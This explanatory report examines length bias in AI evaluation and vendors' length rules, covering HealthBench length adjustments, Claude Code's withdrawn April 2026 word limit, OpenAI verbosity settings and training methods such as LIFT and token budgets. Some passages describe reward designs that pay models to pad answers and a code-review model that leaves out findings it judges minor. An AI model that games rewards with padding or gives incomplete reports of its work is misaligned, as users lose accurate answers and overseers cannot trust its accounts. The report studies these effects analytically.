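Using the pooled coefficient on factual lookups would deduct too much for length. If two equally strong models differed by one unit of length, the wordier one would have a corrected win rate of only 46%. On the other requests, the coefficient must be about 0.38 for the pooled coefficient to be 0.334, so the same correction would deduct slightly too little.

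If length bias explains all of this, a uniform correction is too harsh on simple requests and slightly too lenient on demanding ones, the opposite of the usual worry. But the larger coefficient on demanding requests may partly reflect content that those requests need. If so, the correction removes more real quality from analyses, which averaged 393 words, than from factual lookups, which averaged 168. The coefficients fit both explanations.

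Another result from Miroyan and colleagues suggests caution about treating votes as evidence of useful content. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they checked whether the cited web pages supported the claims in the answers. Voters favoured extra citations almost equally whether they supported the claims (coefficient 0.29) or were irrelevant (0.27).

### Health benchmarks with expert rubrics

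A rubric can specify what a good answer must contain, so rubric scoring should separate content from padding better than voting does. In OpenAI's HealthBench, an AI model scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. Longer answers still have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore reports scores adjusted for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer answers lose points in proportion to the excess, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate.

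The length penalty depends on the version of the test. On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty per 500 characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' requests, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Compared with a 2,000-character answer, a 4,000-character answer therefore loses 5.9, 12.0, 15.7 and 0.8 points respectively. The penalty is largest on HealthBench Hard. That makes sense if answers to hard questions can most easily gain undeserved points through extra text, but it does harm if those questions need longer answers. OpenAI says that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information.

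The choice of rate can decide the ranking. In this table, the last column applies HealthBench Professional's rate to the HealthBench scores, which OpenAI doesn't do:

| Model | Average length, characters | HealthBench, raw | Adjusted at 2.99 | Adjusted at 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
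| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. At the milder rate, it would rank fourth after adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest flagship of the eight, ranks second from last on raw scores but ties for second after the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the eight models. OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional more informative because it believes the older HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further progress.

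Some developers lead with raw scores. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares models by their raw scores on HealthBench Hard, where its medical model scores highest at 51.48. OpenAI's length correction for HealthBench Hard would lower a model's score relative to another's by 7.8 points for every 1,000 characters that its average answer is longer.

Because the adjustment is linear in length, the total deduction depends only on a model's average length. Suppose one model writes 1,000 characters on an easy question and 5,000 on a hard one, while another writes 3,000 on both. On HealthBench Professional, the first model gains 2.9 points on the easy question and loses 8.8 on the hard one, and the second loses 2.9 on each, so both lose 5.9 in total. If the first model's answers suit the questions better, its rubric scores will be higher, and so will its adjusted total. This kind of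 correction therefore doesn't stop a model from adapting its length to the request. As in the value-and-price model, the harm comes from a rate that is too high or too low.

Developers also respond to such adjustments. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents for clinical questions and reports its rubric scores on 525 HealthBench Professional cases by answer length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those of 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. By these averages, going from 2,500 characters to 4,500 would gain three points on the rubric and lose 5.9 to the adjustment. The groups contain different questions, so the averages don't show how lengthening or shortening a particular answer would change its score.

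The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters in typical cases and never to exceed 4,000. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score improved. But the length adjustment alone added 4.7 points for the shorter answers, so the benchmark score could have improved even if the answers had become less complete.

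## Deployed products: a word limit withdrawn and the length rules vendors publish

MDIA's developers could check their character limit against a benchmark score. A length rule's effect is harder to trace in a deployed product, because other changes go out in the same weeks and users may report only that the product got worse. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

### The April 2026 word limit

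In Claude Code, the model makes tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test, writes short passages of text between them, and ends with a final response to the user. On 16 April 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

Anthropic says Opus 4.7 is quite verbose compared with its predecessor, and that this verbosity made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. Besides adding a word limit, the company tried to reduce verbosity through training and the way the product displays the model's thinking. In several weeks of internal tests, it had found no loss of quality from the limit.

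Users had been complaining since early March that Claude's responses were getting worse. While investigating, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the word limit on 20 April.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether 3% means percentage points. On a test of 500 tasks with a solve rate of 80%, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of up to about 2.5 points. A drop in two models is less likely to be due to chance than a drop in one, but running more evaluations also makes a chance drop in at least one of them more likely. The users' complaints don't settle whether the drop was real, since they began more than a month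 before the word limit.

Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line shows its effect only alongside the rest of the prompt, so the same limit might do more or less harm in a different prompt.

The 100-word limit on final responses had an exception, but the 25-word limit between tool calls did not. If the ablation removed the whole line, it can't separate the effects of the two limits, so the case isn't clear evidence that a length limit can do harm even with an exception. InfoQ (2026) quotes the 100-word limit without its exception and describes the result as a 3% drop in quality, which makes the rule look stricter and the evidence broader than they were.

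How the limits lowered the score depends partly on how the evaluation worked. If it ran tests on the finished code, a shorter final message couldn't lower the score directly, so the loss must have come from earlier in the task. If it graded written answers, such as a list of faults in a program, the 100-word limit could have lowered the score by itself.

A limit on working text could do harm because the model can reread that text later in the task. Twenty-five words are enough to announce a test run, but perhaps not to explain why the model has ruled out two causes of a fault and suspects a third. The model can also keep such details in its hidden reasoning, and a separate bug in Claude Code shows what can happen when that reasoning is lost. From 26 March, in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, the software deleted older reasoning on every later turn instead of only once. Claude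 became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The comparison is only suggestive, because the bug deleted reasoning instead of shortening visible text.

The limit on final responses could make the model leave out things it had found. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a similar problem in code review. A model told to report only serious faults may investigate just as thoroughly but leave out any it considers minor. It can then report a smaller share of the real faults, even though it has become better at finding them. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding and filtering the list in a separate step.

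Despite these uncertainties, the case includes a reported drop in programming performance from a limit on visible text, which the prompt experiments lacked. Anthropic gives no matching figure for simple requests, so the case doesn't show that the limit hurts programming more than simple requests.

### The effort default

Anthropic had already reversed another attempt to save tokens and time, this time by reducing hidden reasoning. On 4 March it had lowered Claude Code's default effort level, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but responded much faster on most tasks.

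Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after users said they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. The default then became extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

That preference is reasonable because users can notice the wait under a high default and turn the effort down, while a low default may give them a worse answer without their knowing that more effort would have improved it. The same applies to visible text, since a reader can skip an unnecessary paragraph but may not notice a missing warning. But the feedback came from users of a coding tool, and those who liked the faster responses had less reason to write in. Some users had also complained in February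 about too much thinking.

Anthropic also doesn't say how the loss in its internal tests was distributed across tasks. A slight average drop could mean a small loss on every task or a large loss on a few hard ones.

More effort does not always help. Anthropic writes that longer thinking generally produces better output, but warns in its guide to Opus 4.8 that the maximum setting can lead to overthinking. OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-5.5* that higher effort can reduce quality when a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point.

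### Cutting the prompt in July

In July 2026, Anthropic described a much larger change in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. The company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

In the old prompt, Anthropic limited the length of code comments, the notes that programmers leave for each other inside a program. It instructed the model to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic acknowledges that this was wrong for some requests, because users have their own preferences and very complex code may need a longer explanation. It accepted this drawback because older models often wrote incorrect comments. In the new prompt, it instructs the model to match the comment density of the surrounding code.

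The old limit thus guarded against wrong comments as well as long ones. As models made fewer mistakes, that benefit shrank, while the harm to complex code remained. A length limit can become too strict when a better model arrives, even if users' needs haven't changed. The new instruction sets a conditional length norm, based on the comments already in the file the model is editing. Its weakness is that if a file has too few comments, the code the model adds will tend to have too few as well.

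Anthropic's staff also found contradictory instructions in their own sessions. A single request could include instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more carefully first. A rule meant to shorten the output may therefore lengthen the reasoning when it conflicts with another instruction.

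The claim of no measurable loss deserves some caution, because internal tests had also found no regressions from the April word limit until engineers used a broader set of evaluations. And because Anthropic removed so much of the prompt, the result doesn't show what effect any single length rule had.

In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI similarly reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and reduced total tokens by 41% to 66% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. OpenAI describes these figures as directional and expects results to vary. The figures concern shorter instructions to the model, so they are not evidence that shorter answers are better.

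Anthropic's July account covers the limit on comments but not the 25-word and 100-word limits. Readers also cannot check an official text to see whether a similar rule has returned, because Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps but not the one for Claude Code (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic still includes length instructions in its advice to other developers. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model writes longer responses by default than earlier Opus models and readily narrates its work. To reduce the narration, it suggests asking for one sentence before the first tool call, then brief updates only when the model finds something important or changes direction. It also suggests that the final message begin with the outcome. These instructions cover the same text as the April limits, but they mostly specify when the model should write and what it should put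 first, rather than how many words it may use.

Anthropic is less consistent about using examples to show the desired style. Its guides to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 recommend positive examples of concise communication. But Willison, in notes on a conversation with members of the Claude Code team, calls putting examples in the system prompt outdated for newer models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

### OpenAI's defaults and verbosity setting

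OpenAI's general policy on length dates from the first version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours, which OpenAI intended to show how a model should balance competing aims. This default sets no word count. The *Model Spec* (2025) lets users and developers override guideline-level defaults because no default will suit everyone, so a developer's word limit would take precedence over a default of this kind.

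For developers, the more direct control is the verbosity setting OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the low level as terse with minimal prose, the default medium level as balanced, and the high level as suitable for audits, teaching and handing work over, where readers often need the detail. According to OpenAI's *Deployment checklist*, medium and high also tend to produce longer, better organized output for coding, while low keeps it more minimal. This advice includes no accuracy figures for the three levels.

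A developer can choose a different verbosity level for each request. Setting it to low for every request in effect applies a uniform preference for brevity, although the model can still write more on some requests than on others. The same level can also produce different lengths on different models. OpenAI says low verbosity makes GPT-5.5 more concise than it made GPT-5.4, so moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 can shorten answers even at the same setting.

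It is less clear how reliably the setting works. In the OpenAI community forum discussion *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reported that low verbosity had no effect when reasoning was off. According to another comment, the setting did reach the model, as a number from 1 to 10, with low at 1, medium at 2 and high at 5. Both reports are unverified. If the second is right, the setting is another instruction that the model interprets rather than a token cap.

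OpenAI's advice has moved from setting numerical limits towards specifying the content an answer should keep. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends clear and concrete length constraints, such as a default of a few sentences, especially for business uses and coding agents. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI still suggests word budgets where a product needs them, such as under 400 words for a senior business audience. But for matters of judgment, it advises against absolute rules and prefers decision rules.

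For GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that old instructions such as "Be concise" may be unnecessary and can make answers too brief. It recommends stating what a short answer must contain: the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next action. The model should cut introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background first.

Unlike a word or token limit, this advice separates padding from content. It might also help with false-premise questions like those in Phare, since correcting the premise would count as an important caveat. But OpenAI reports no test of the recommended wording, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

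### Anthropic's guides

*SpecEval* (2025) describes Anthropic as training its models on a "constitution" of behavioural principles. Anthropic's prompting guides deal with length more directly. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 adjusts response length to its estimate of the task's complexity, which usually means shorter answers to simple lookups and much longer ones for open-ended analysis. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes the same behaviour in that model.

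This is also a conditional length norm, but how well it works depends on how the model judges complexity. A task that is simple for the model may still need a long answer, as with the tyre change.

Anthropic suggests that developers who want shorter answers from Opus 5 instruct it to give focused, concise responses with short caveats. Its sample instruction also limits explanations to a high-level summary unless the user specifically asks for depth. This makes explanations short by default, even though they are among the answers most likely to need length. The Claude Code users had wanted the reverse for reasoning effort, with the higher level as the default and the lower one on request.

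Anthropic treats documents the model writes to disk separately from its conversational replies. Opus 5 tends to write longer documents than earlier models did, and Anthropic suggests telling it to match their length to what the task needs, without filler or repeated summaries. A coding assistant could therefore have separate length rules for its progress updates, its final message and a report it writes along the way.

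Both companies also distinguish the length of an answer from the reasoning behind it. Anthropic says that lowering the effort on Opus 5 can reduce its thinking but doesn't reliably shorten its response, and YapBench showed much the same for GPT-5.2. OpenAI tells developers to treat the length of the final answer as separate from the quality of the reasoning.

The companies' descriptions and suggested instructions differ from model to model:

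| Model | Default length, according to the vendor | Suggested way to get shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | More concise and direct | Low verbosity, with a word budget if needed |
| GPT-5.6 | More concise than GPT-5.5 | Low verbosity, with a list of what the answer must keep |
| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed, with lists and tables | Low verbosity, or a request for concise paragraphs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Depends on the estimated complexity of the task | Ask for focused answers without non-essential context |
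| Claude Opus 5 | Longer than earlier Opus models | Ask for brevity, with in-depth explanations only on request |

The description of Astra comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Default answer length does not steadily rise or fall from one model to the next, so a brevity instruction written for one model may be too strict or too weak for its successor. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists response length among the differences between Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, but not among those between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, which suggests that the default changed little between those two.

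### Stated policy and measured length

The companies' statements about default length sometimes conflict with each other or with measurements. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes the model as less verbose by default than Opus 4.6, but the company's account of the April word limit describes Opus 4.7 as quite verbose compared with its predecessor. Both could be true if the model writes less on simple tasks and more on hard ones, or if its visible answers are shorter but its reasoning is longer. Neither account gives token counts.

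OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as more concise. In its HealthBench data, GPT-5.6 Sol's average answer was 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's and Luna's was 17% shorter, but Terra's was only 1% shorter. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.5's default style as more concise, yet its answers were about 2% longer than GPT-5.4's. These data are only a rough check, because health questions are one kind of request and a model can be more concise elsewhere.

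Anthropic also observed in multi-turn safety tests that Opus 5's responses tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable. Besides taking more of the reader's time, the extra detail may be dangerous if the conversation is moving towards a harmful subject.

Researchers have begun to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* compares models' behavior with their developers' specifications and finds significant gaps. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI present tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which covers style as well as honesty and safety.

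Such tests measure whether a model follows a rule, but a model could obey a word limit perfectly and still give worse answers. Detecting this requires comparing answer quality with and without the rule. After the April case, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised a gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

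## Setting length request by request: methods and their limits

Removing a length rule from a system prompt and rerunning the tests can show that the rule does harm, but not how long each answer should have been. A conditional length norm has to fit the length to each request, which requires a signal of how much text the request calls for, a way to act on that signal, and a check that the answers got better.

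### Word limits in the request

The simplest signal is a length the user states. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that many requests leave the right length undefined. "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the tennis player, could call for a few sentences or a document of several pages. The context often determines which is better, since a voice assistant and a laptop suit answers of different lengths, but the request doesn't include that context.

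They added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval instructions. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given to the plain instruction, and an AI judge compared each new answer with that shortest one. An answer over the limit lost automatically. The last column below divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit, which gives the win rate among answers that obeyed:

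| Model | Average words, no limit | Average words, with limit | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 180 | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 223 | 158 | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 302 | 154 | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

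GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the length limit half the time, but the instruction still shortened its average answer by about a third, so it worked more as a request for brevity than as a limit. Llama 3 70B won most often because it stayed within the limit most often, although the GPT-4 models did better when they complied. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the violation rates are out of date.

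Yuan and colleagues then trained models to follow length limits, using a method they call length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). If raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one, LIFT makes two new comparisons from that pair. One adds a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, and keeps the preference. The other adds a random limit between 120 and 200 words, say 150, and reverses the preference because the 200-word answer exceeds the limit. If raters had preferred the shorter answer, both new comparisons would keep the preference.

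LIFT uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. On Llama 2 70B, LIFT reduced violations of the length limit from 65.8% under ordinary DPO to 7.1% and raised the win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%. Nearly all of the gain in win rate came from obeying the limit, since among answers within the limit, the win rate rose only from 13.5% to 14.6%.

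R-DPO, a variant of DPO that adds a uniform length penalty, shortened the model's answers at its stronger setting but still left 45% of them over the limit. When Yuan and colleagues cut every limit by 90%, models trained with ordinary DPO or R-DPO exceeded most of the limits, while the model trained with LIFT exceeded fewer than 10%.

An answer can obey a length limit and still be useless. In one published example, a user asks for help improving their handwriting. The LIFT-trained model gives advice on practice, posture and grip when limited to 40 words, but when limited to 20, it says it would be happy to help and gives no advice.

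### Comparing requests instead of answers

LIFT changes which answer wins, so it sometimes teaches a model to prefer the answer that raters liked less. Cai, Zhu and colleagues try to avoid this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026).

They first checked how much ordinary reward models use the request. They kept each pair of answers but replaced the request with the words "empty prompt" or with a random request. Six reward models had agreed with the raters on 56% to 64% of the original comparisons, and did about as well when the request was missing or wrong. They chose the same answer as before in 85% to 92% of cases. Some agreement is natural, because a well-written answer looks better than a careless one whatever the request. But raters had preferred the longer answer in 60% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer one would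 have scored about as well. A reward model that barely uses the request can't identify which requests need long answers.

Their method turns the comparison around. It holds the answer y fixed and asks which of two requests the answer suits better:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | y) = exp(R(x₁, y)) / [exp(R(x₁, y)) + exp(R(x₂, y))]

Suppose raters preferred a 150-word answer to a 300-word one. Training then adds two comparisons to the original:

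1. For the 150-word answer, the plain request should score higher than the same request with "in 100 words or less", because the answer breaks that limit.
2. For the 300-word answer, the request with "in 400 words or less" should score higher than the plain one, because the answer meets that limit.

Both sides of each new comparison have the same answer, so the reward model can't pick the winner from length alone and has to use the limit in the request. Training needs both kinds of comparison. With only the 100-word kind, a request with a limit would always lose, and the model could learn to penalize every limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy on length instructions fell to between 33% and 46%, worse than guessing.

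It is less clear why this should weaken a general preference for long answers. If the score includes a bonus of b for every word, b cancels out of the new comparisons, so they don't change it. The ordinary comparisons still increase it. The benefit may come from making the reward model use the request more.

The test of quality was well designed for detecting length bias. GPT-4o rewrote each pair of answers twice, so that the preferred answer was the shorter one in one version and the longer one in the other. A model that always chose the longer answer would score exactly 50%. Twenty volunteers judged 10 rewritten pairs each and agreed with the intended preference 90.5% of the time. Accuracy is in percent:

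| Training data | Base model | Uncorrected | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| OpenAssistant | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 58.7 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.1 | 64.1 | 69.2 |

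The test pairs come from OpenAssistant, but the training comparisons in the last three rows come from elsewhere. In those rows, the method leads ODIN by 0.3 to 5.1 points, down from 5.5 to 11.5 points in the others. The response-conditioned models still judged 85% to 91% of length instructions correctly, while the uncorrected and ODIN models scored between 49% and 59%, little better than guessing.

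A small Qwen2 assistant trained with the response-conditioned 7-billion-parameter reward model wrote answers less than half as long as one trained with the uncorrected version. Its win rate over the starting model was 49.3%, compared with 40.3% for the uncorrected version and 45.0% for ODIN.

Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO, and they tested a kind of instruction that Yuan and colleagues had left out, which sets a minimum number of words. They compared their method with ordinary DPO and with LIFT-plus, their extended version of LIFT. Each cell gives the share of answers that met the minimum, then the share that beat the starting model's answer on content:

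| Model | Ordinary DPO | LIFT-plus | Response-conditioned DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 99.8%, 27.9% | 99.9%, 5.9% | 99.9%, 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.3%, 35.8% | 99.9%, 26.5% | 100%, 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 89.0%, 36.0% | 99.8%, 9.7% | 97.5%, 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.3%, 45.1% | 99.9%, 33.7% | 99.9%, 59.9% |

LIFT-plus met almost every minimum length, but on all four models its answers won less often than those from ordinary training. A developer who measured only compliance with length instructions would have considered it a success. During reward-model training, accuracy on length instructions also rose quickly, while accuracy on quality peaked and then began to fall.

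The method roughly doubles the number of training comparisons, but Cai and colleagues note that building the extra ones requires no other language model, which keeps them cheap. Adding 40% of the extra comparisons produced a little over 60% of the full gain in accuracy. Cai and colleagues tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Most requests, though, state no length limit. The method then works as another uniform correction, intended to give two answers with the same content the same score whatever their length. It helps when someone asks for 100 words, but it doesn't determine how long an explanation of inflation should be.

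### Token budgets for reasoning

A user or developer can also set a budget for hidden reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, train a reasoning model to follow a token budget given in its prompt. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two versions of the reward. The exact version penalizes any distance from the budget, in either direction. With n for the tokens used and N for the budget, the reward has the form

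correctness − α·|N − n|

where correctness is 1 or 0. Take a budget of 1,000 tokens and, for illustration, an α of 0.0003. A correct response of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 1. One of 1,500 tokens earns 0.85, and so does one of 500. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens earns 0.

Now suppose the problem needs 5,000 tokens. Solving it earns 1 − 0.0003 × 4,000, or −0.2, so a wrong answer within the budget pays better. With a budget of 4,000, the same solution earns 0.7. If L is the number of tokens the problem needs and the budget is below that, solving it pays only when

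α < 1/(L − N)

This is PACE's bound with the budget subtracted from the length. A suitable budget therefore loosens the bound for a hard problem without changing α. On easy problems, however, the exact version encourages padding. A 50-token solution to an equation earns only 0.715 with a budget of 1,000, so the model can increase its reward by writing more, up to the budget. The maximum version corrects this by treating the budget as a soft upper limit, so the model can use fewer tokens.

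NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both versions in a larger system. The developers added an instruction to think for at most N tokens, with N drawn from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. They trained with the exact reward for about 300 steps to teach control, then with the maximum reward for about 100 steps to shorten the reasoning where possible.

Aggarwal and Welleck report that their model, L1, trades off accuracy against compute smoothly and that its 1.5-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o at equal reasoning lengths. These results show that the control works well, but someone still has to choose the budget. Wu and colleagues object that a budget set too low reduces accuracy and one set too high wastes tokens. Using a single budget for every question would explain why L1 cut a larger share of its reasoning on hard questions than on easy ones in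 OptimalThinkingBench.

People also rarely know in advance how many tokens a problem will need. They can more easily say how long an answer they want to read, using a word limit or a vendor's verbosity setting. A token budget for reasoning suits developers who can measure accuracy at several budgets on a known kind of task.

### Rules by kind of task and by quality

When nobody states a length, a developer can set it by type of request. Anthropic did so as early as 2024, when it used Claude 3's system prompt to tell the model to answer very simple questions concisely and complex or open-ended questions thoroughly. That year, Yuan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

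Their own data bear on whether the type of task matters. They ran several versions of Llama 2 70B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, without any length limits. An AI judge scored the answers out of 10:

| Training | Average words | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | The other five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 189 | 5.30 | 8.74 |
| R-DPO, weaker penalty | 181 | 4.17 | 8.14 |
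| R-DPO, stronger penalty | 163 | 3.53 | 8.33 |
| LIFT | 275 | 4.77 | 9.21 |

This is a rare measurement of D for visible answers by kind of task. The stronger uniform penalty lowered scores by 1.77 points on mathematics, coding and reasoning, and by 0.41 points on other tasks, including writing, role-play and the humanities. The direction of this difference fits the view that uniform penalties mainly harm demanding work.

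The answer lengths leave the cause of the lower scores in doubt. The weaker penalty shortened the average answer by only eight words, yet scores on the demanding categories had already fallen by 1.13 points. Either the shortening was concentrated in those categories, which the overall average would hide, or the penalty disrupted training in some other way. LIFT produced the longest answers and still scored half a point below ordinary DPO on those categories, although with about 30 questions a gap of that size could be noise. Llama 2 has no hidden reasoning, so shortening its answers also shortened its reasoning. The humanities, the category most like long explanation, is in the group whose scores fell little.

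Task labels are also coarse. In Lee, Rush and Vafa's experiments, the best reasoning length varied widely even within one kind of puzzle. In OptimalThinkingBench, models lost accuracy when a sorting program sent some hard questions to the wrong mode. Both results concern reasoning length, but a wrong label could make visible answers worse too. A request to "fix this line" may need one character changed or an explanation of why the whole function is wrong.

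Another approach rewards brevity only after quality is secure. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes GRPO-λ, which addresses a failure in which accuracy abruptly collapses as responses get shorter, often early in training. GRPO-λ penalizes length only on the problems the model already solves most often. Like the penalties scaled by solve rate, it needs a program that can check the answers.

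### When the request gives no clue

No program can check an explanation of inflation, so a developer can't use a solve rate to decide when brevity is safe. The developer could instead have a judge score the answers and give a bonus for brevity only to those above a threshold.

This rule could reward padding if the judge favors longer answers. Suppose a short answer must score 8 out of 10 to receive the bonus, and the judge adds a point for every 200 extra words, whatever they contain. A brief answer that deserves 7.5 gets no bonus, but with 200 words of padding it scores 8.5 and gets one. The rule rewards brevity only once an answer has reached the threshold.

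A developer might instead sample several answers to each request and measure how steeply the score rises with length. But the slope reflects both the reader's need for detail and the judge's bias, and scores for one request aren't enough to separate the two. The part of ALBM that reads the request has the same problem, because it learns from raters' choices. The experiment with missing requests in Cai and colleagues' paper comes closest to testing this objection. Its results support the objection for ordinary reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, but large modern judges might use the request much more.

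Fein and colleagues sensibly require that length make no difference to a judge's scores once correctness is fixed. Scores may still be related to length overall, but wordiness alone must not make a judge prefer a wrong answer. The researchers could test this on school mathematics because a correct solution can be made longer or shorter and remain correct. Explanations are harder to test, since adding a worked example changes what the reader learns. A comparable test might randomly assign readers explanations of different lengths and then quiz them on the subject.

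Automatic win rates can't replace that test. Yuan and colleagues varied only the length instruction for a single model, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%. They conclude that developers can still manipulate this score despite the length correction. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, though, because the very short answers were probably worse.

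Even a perfect judge couldn't tell from some requests who is asking. A child who types "explain inflation" may need a short answer about the price of ice cream, while an economist who types the same words may want a comparison of competing theories. A developer could supply some of the missing context, for example by stating in the system prompt that the product is for primary schools, but a general assistant serves both readers.

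An assistant that guesses the reader from a profile may set length based on a wrong assumption. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) compares the lengths of preferred and rejected answers for different imagined users. The lengths were nearly equal overall, but the preferred answers were clearly longer for the group of personas based on AI professors. The researchers suggest this reflects an assumption that professors want every available detail, and GPT-4's reasoning about that group used the word "expert" unusually often. Real professors might want less detail because they already know the background. The result shows that the assumed reader can change the preferred length, but it doesn't show that the assumption is right.

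### A short answer with an offer of more

An assistant can give a short answer and offer to continue, which lets the user choose the length instead of the assistant guessing it. Continuing takes another turn, and the value-and-price model gives a rough idea of when that extra turn is worthwhile.

Suppose half the people who send a request need little text (t = 100) and half need more (t = 400), and each token lowers a reader's net value by 0.0005, as before. The best lengths are 300 tokens for the first group and 644 for the second. An assistant that can't tell the groups apart and answers once does best with about 427 tokens, which gives the first group 0.028 less net value than their best length would and the second group 0.035 less. If it instead writes 300 tokens and offers more, the first group gets their best answer right away, and the second group can get theirs but has to ask for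 it.

The offer is better on average if the burden of asking is below 0.063, equivalent to reading about 126 tokens. In a chat, typing "yes, more detail" is probably less of a burden than that. The burden may be greater when the full answer takes a minute to arrive, and a program that passes the answer straight to another program can't ask at all. The offer has a greater advantage if only a few readers want the longer answer.

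The calculation assumes that readers know when they need more. Someone who asks about an event that never happened has no reason to ask for more if the short answer accepts the premise. A novice given half the steps for changing a tyre may also believe they have all of them. So corrections, warnings and necessary steps belong in the short answer, and only optional background can wait for a second turn. The 20-word reply about handwriting fails this test because it contains only the offer.

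Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tested offers of this kind, because their judges compared single answers. An offer to say more earns no credit in such a comparison, even if the user would have accepted it. A fair test would let the conversation continue and measure how much text the user read and whether they got what they needed.
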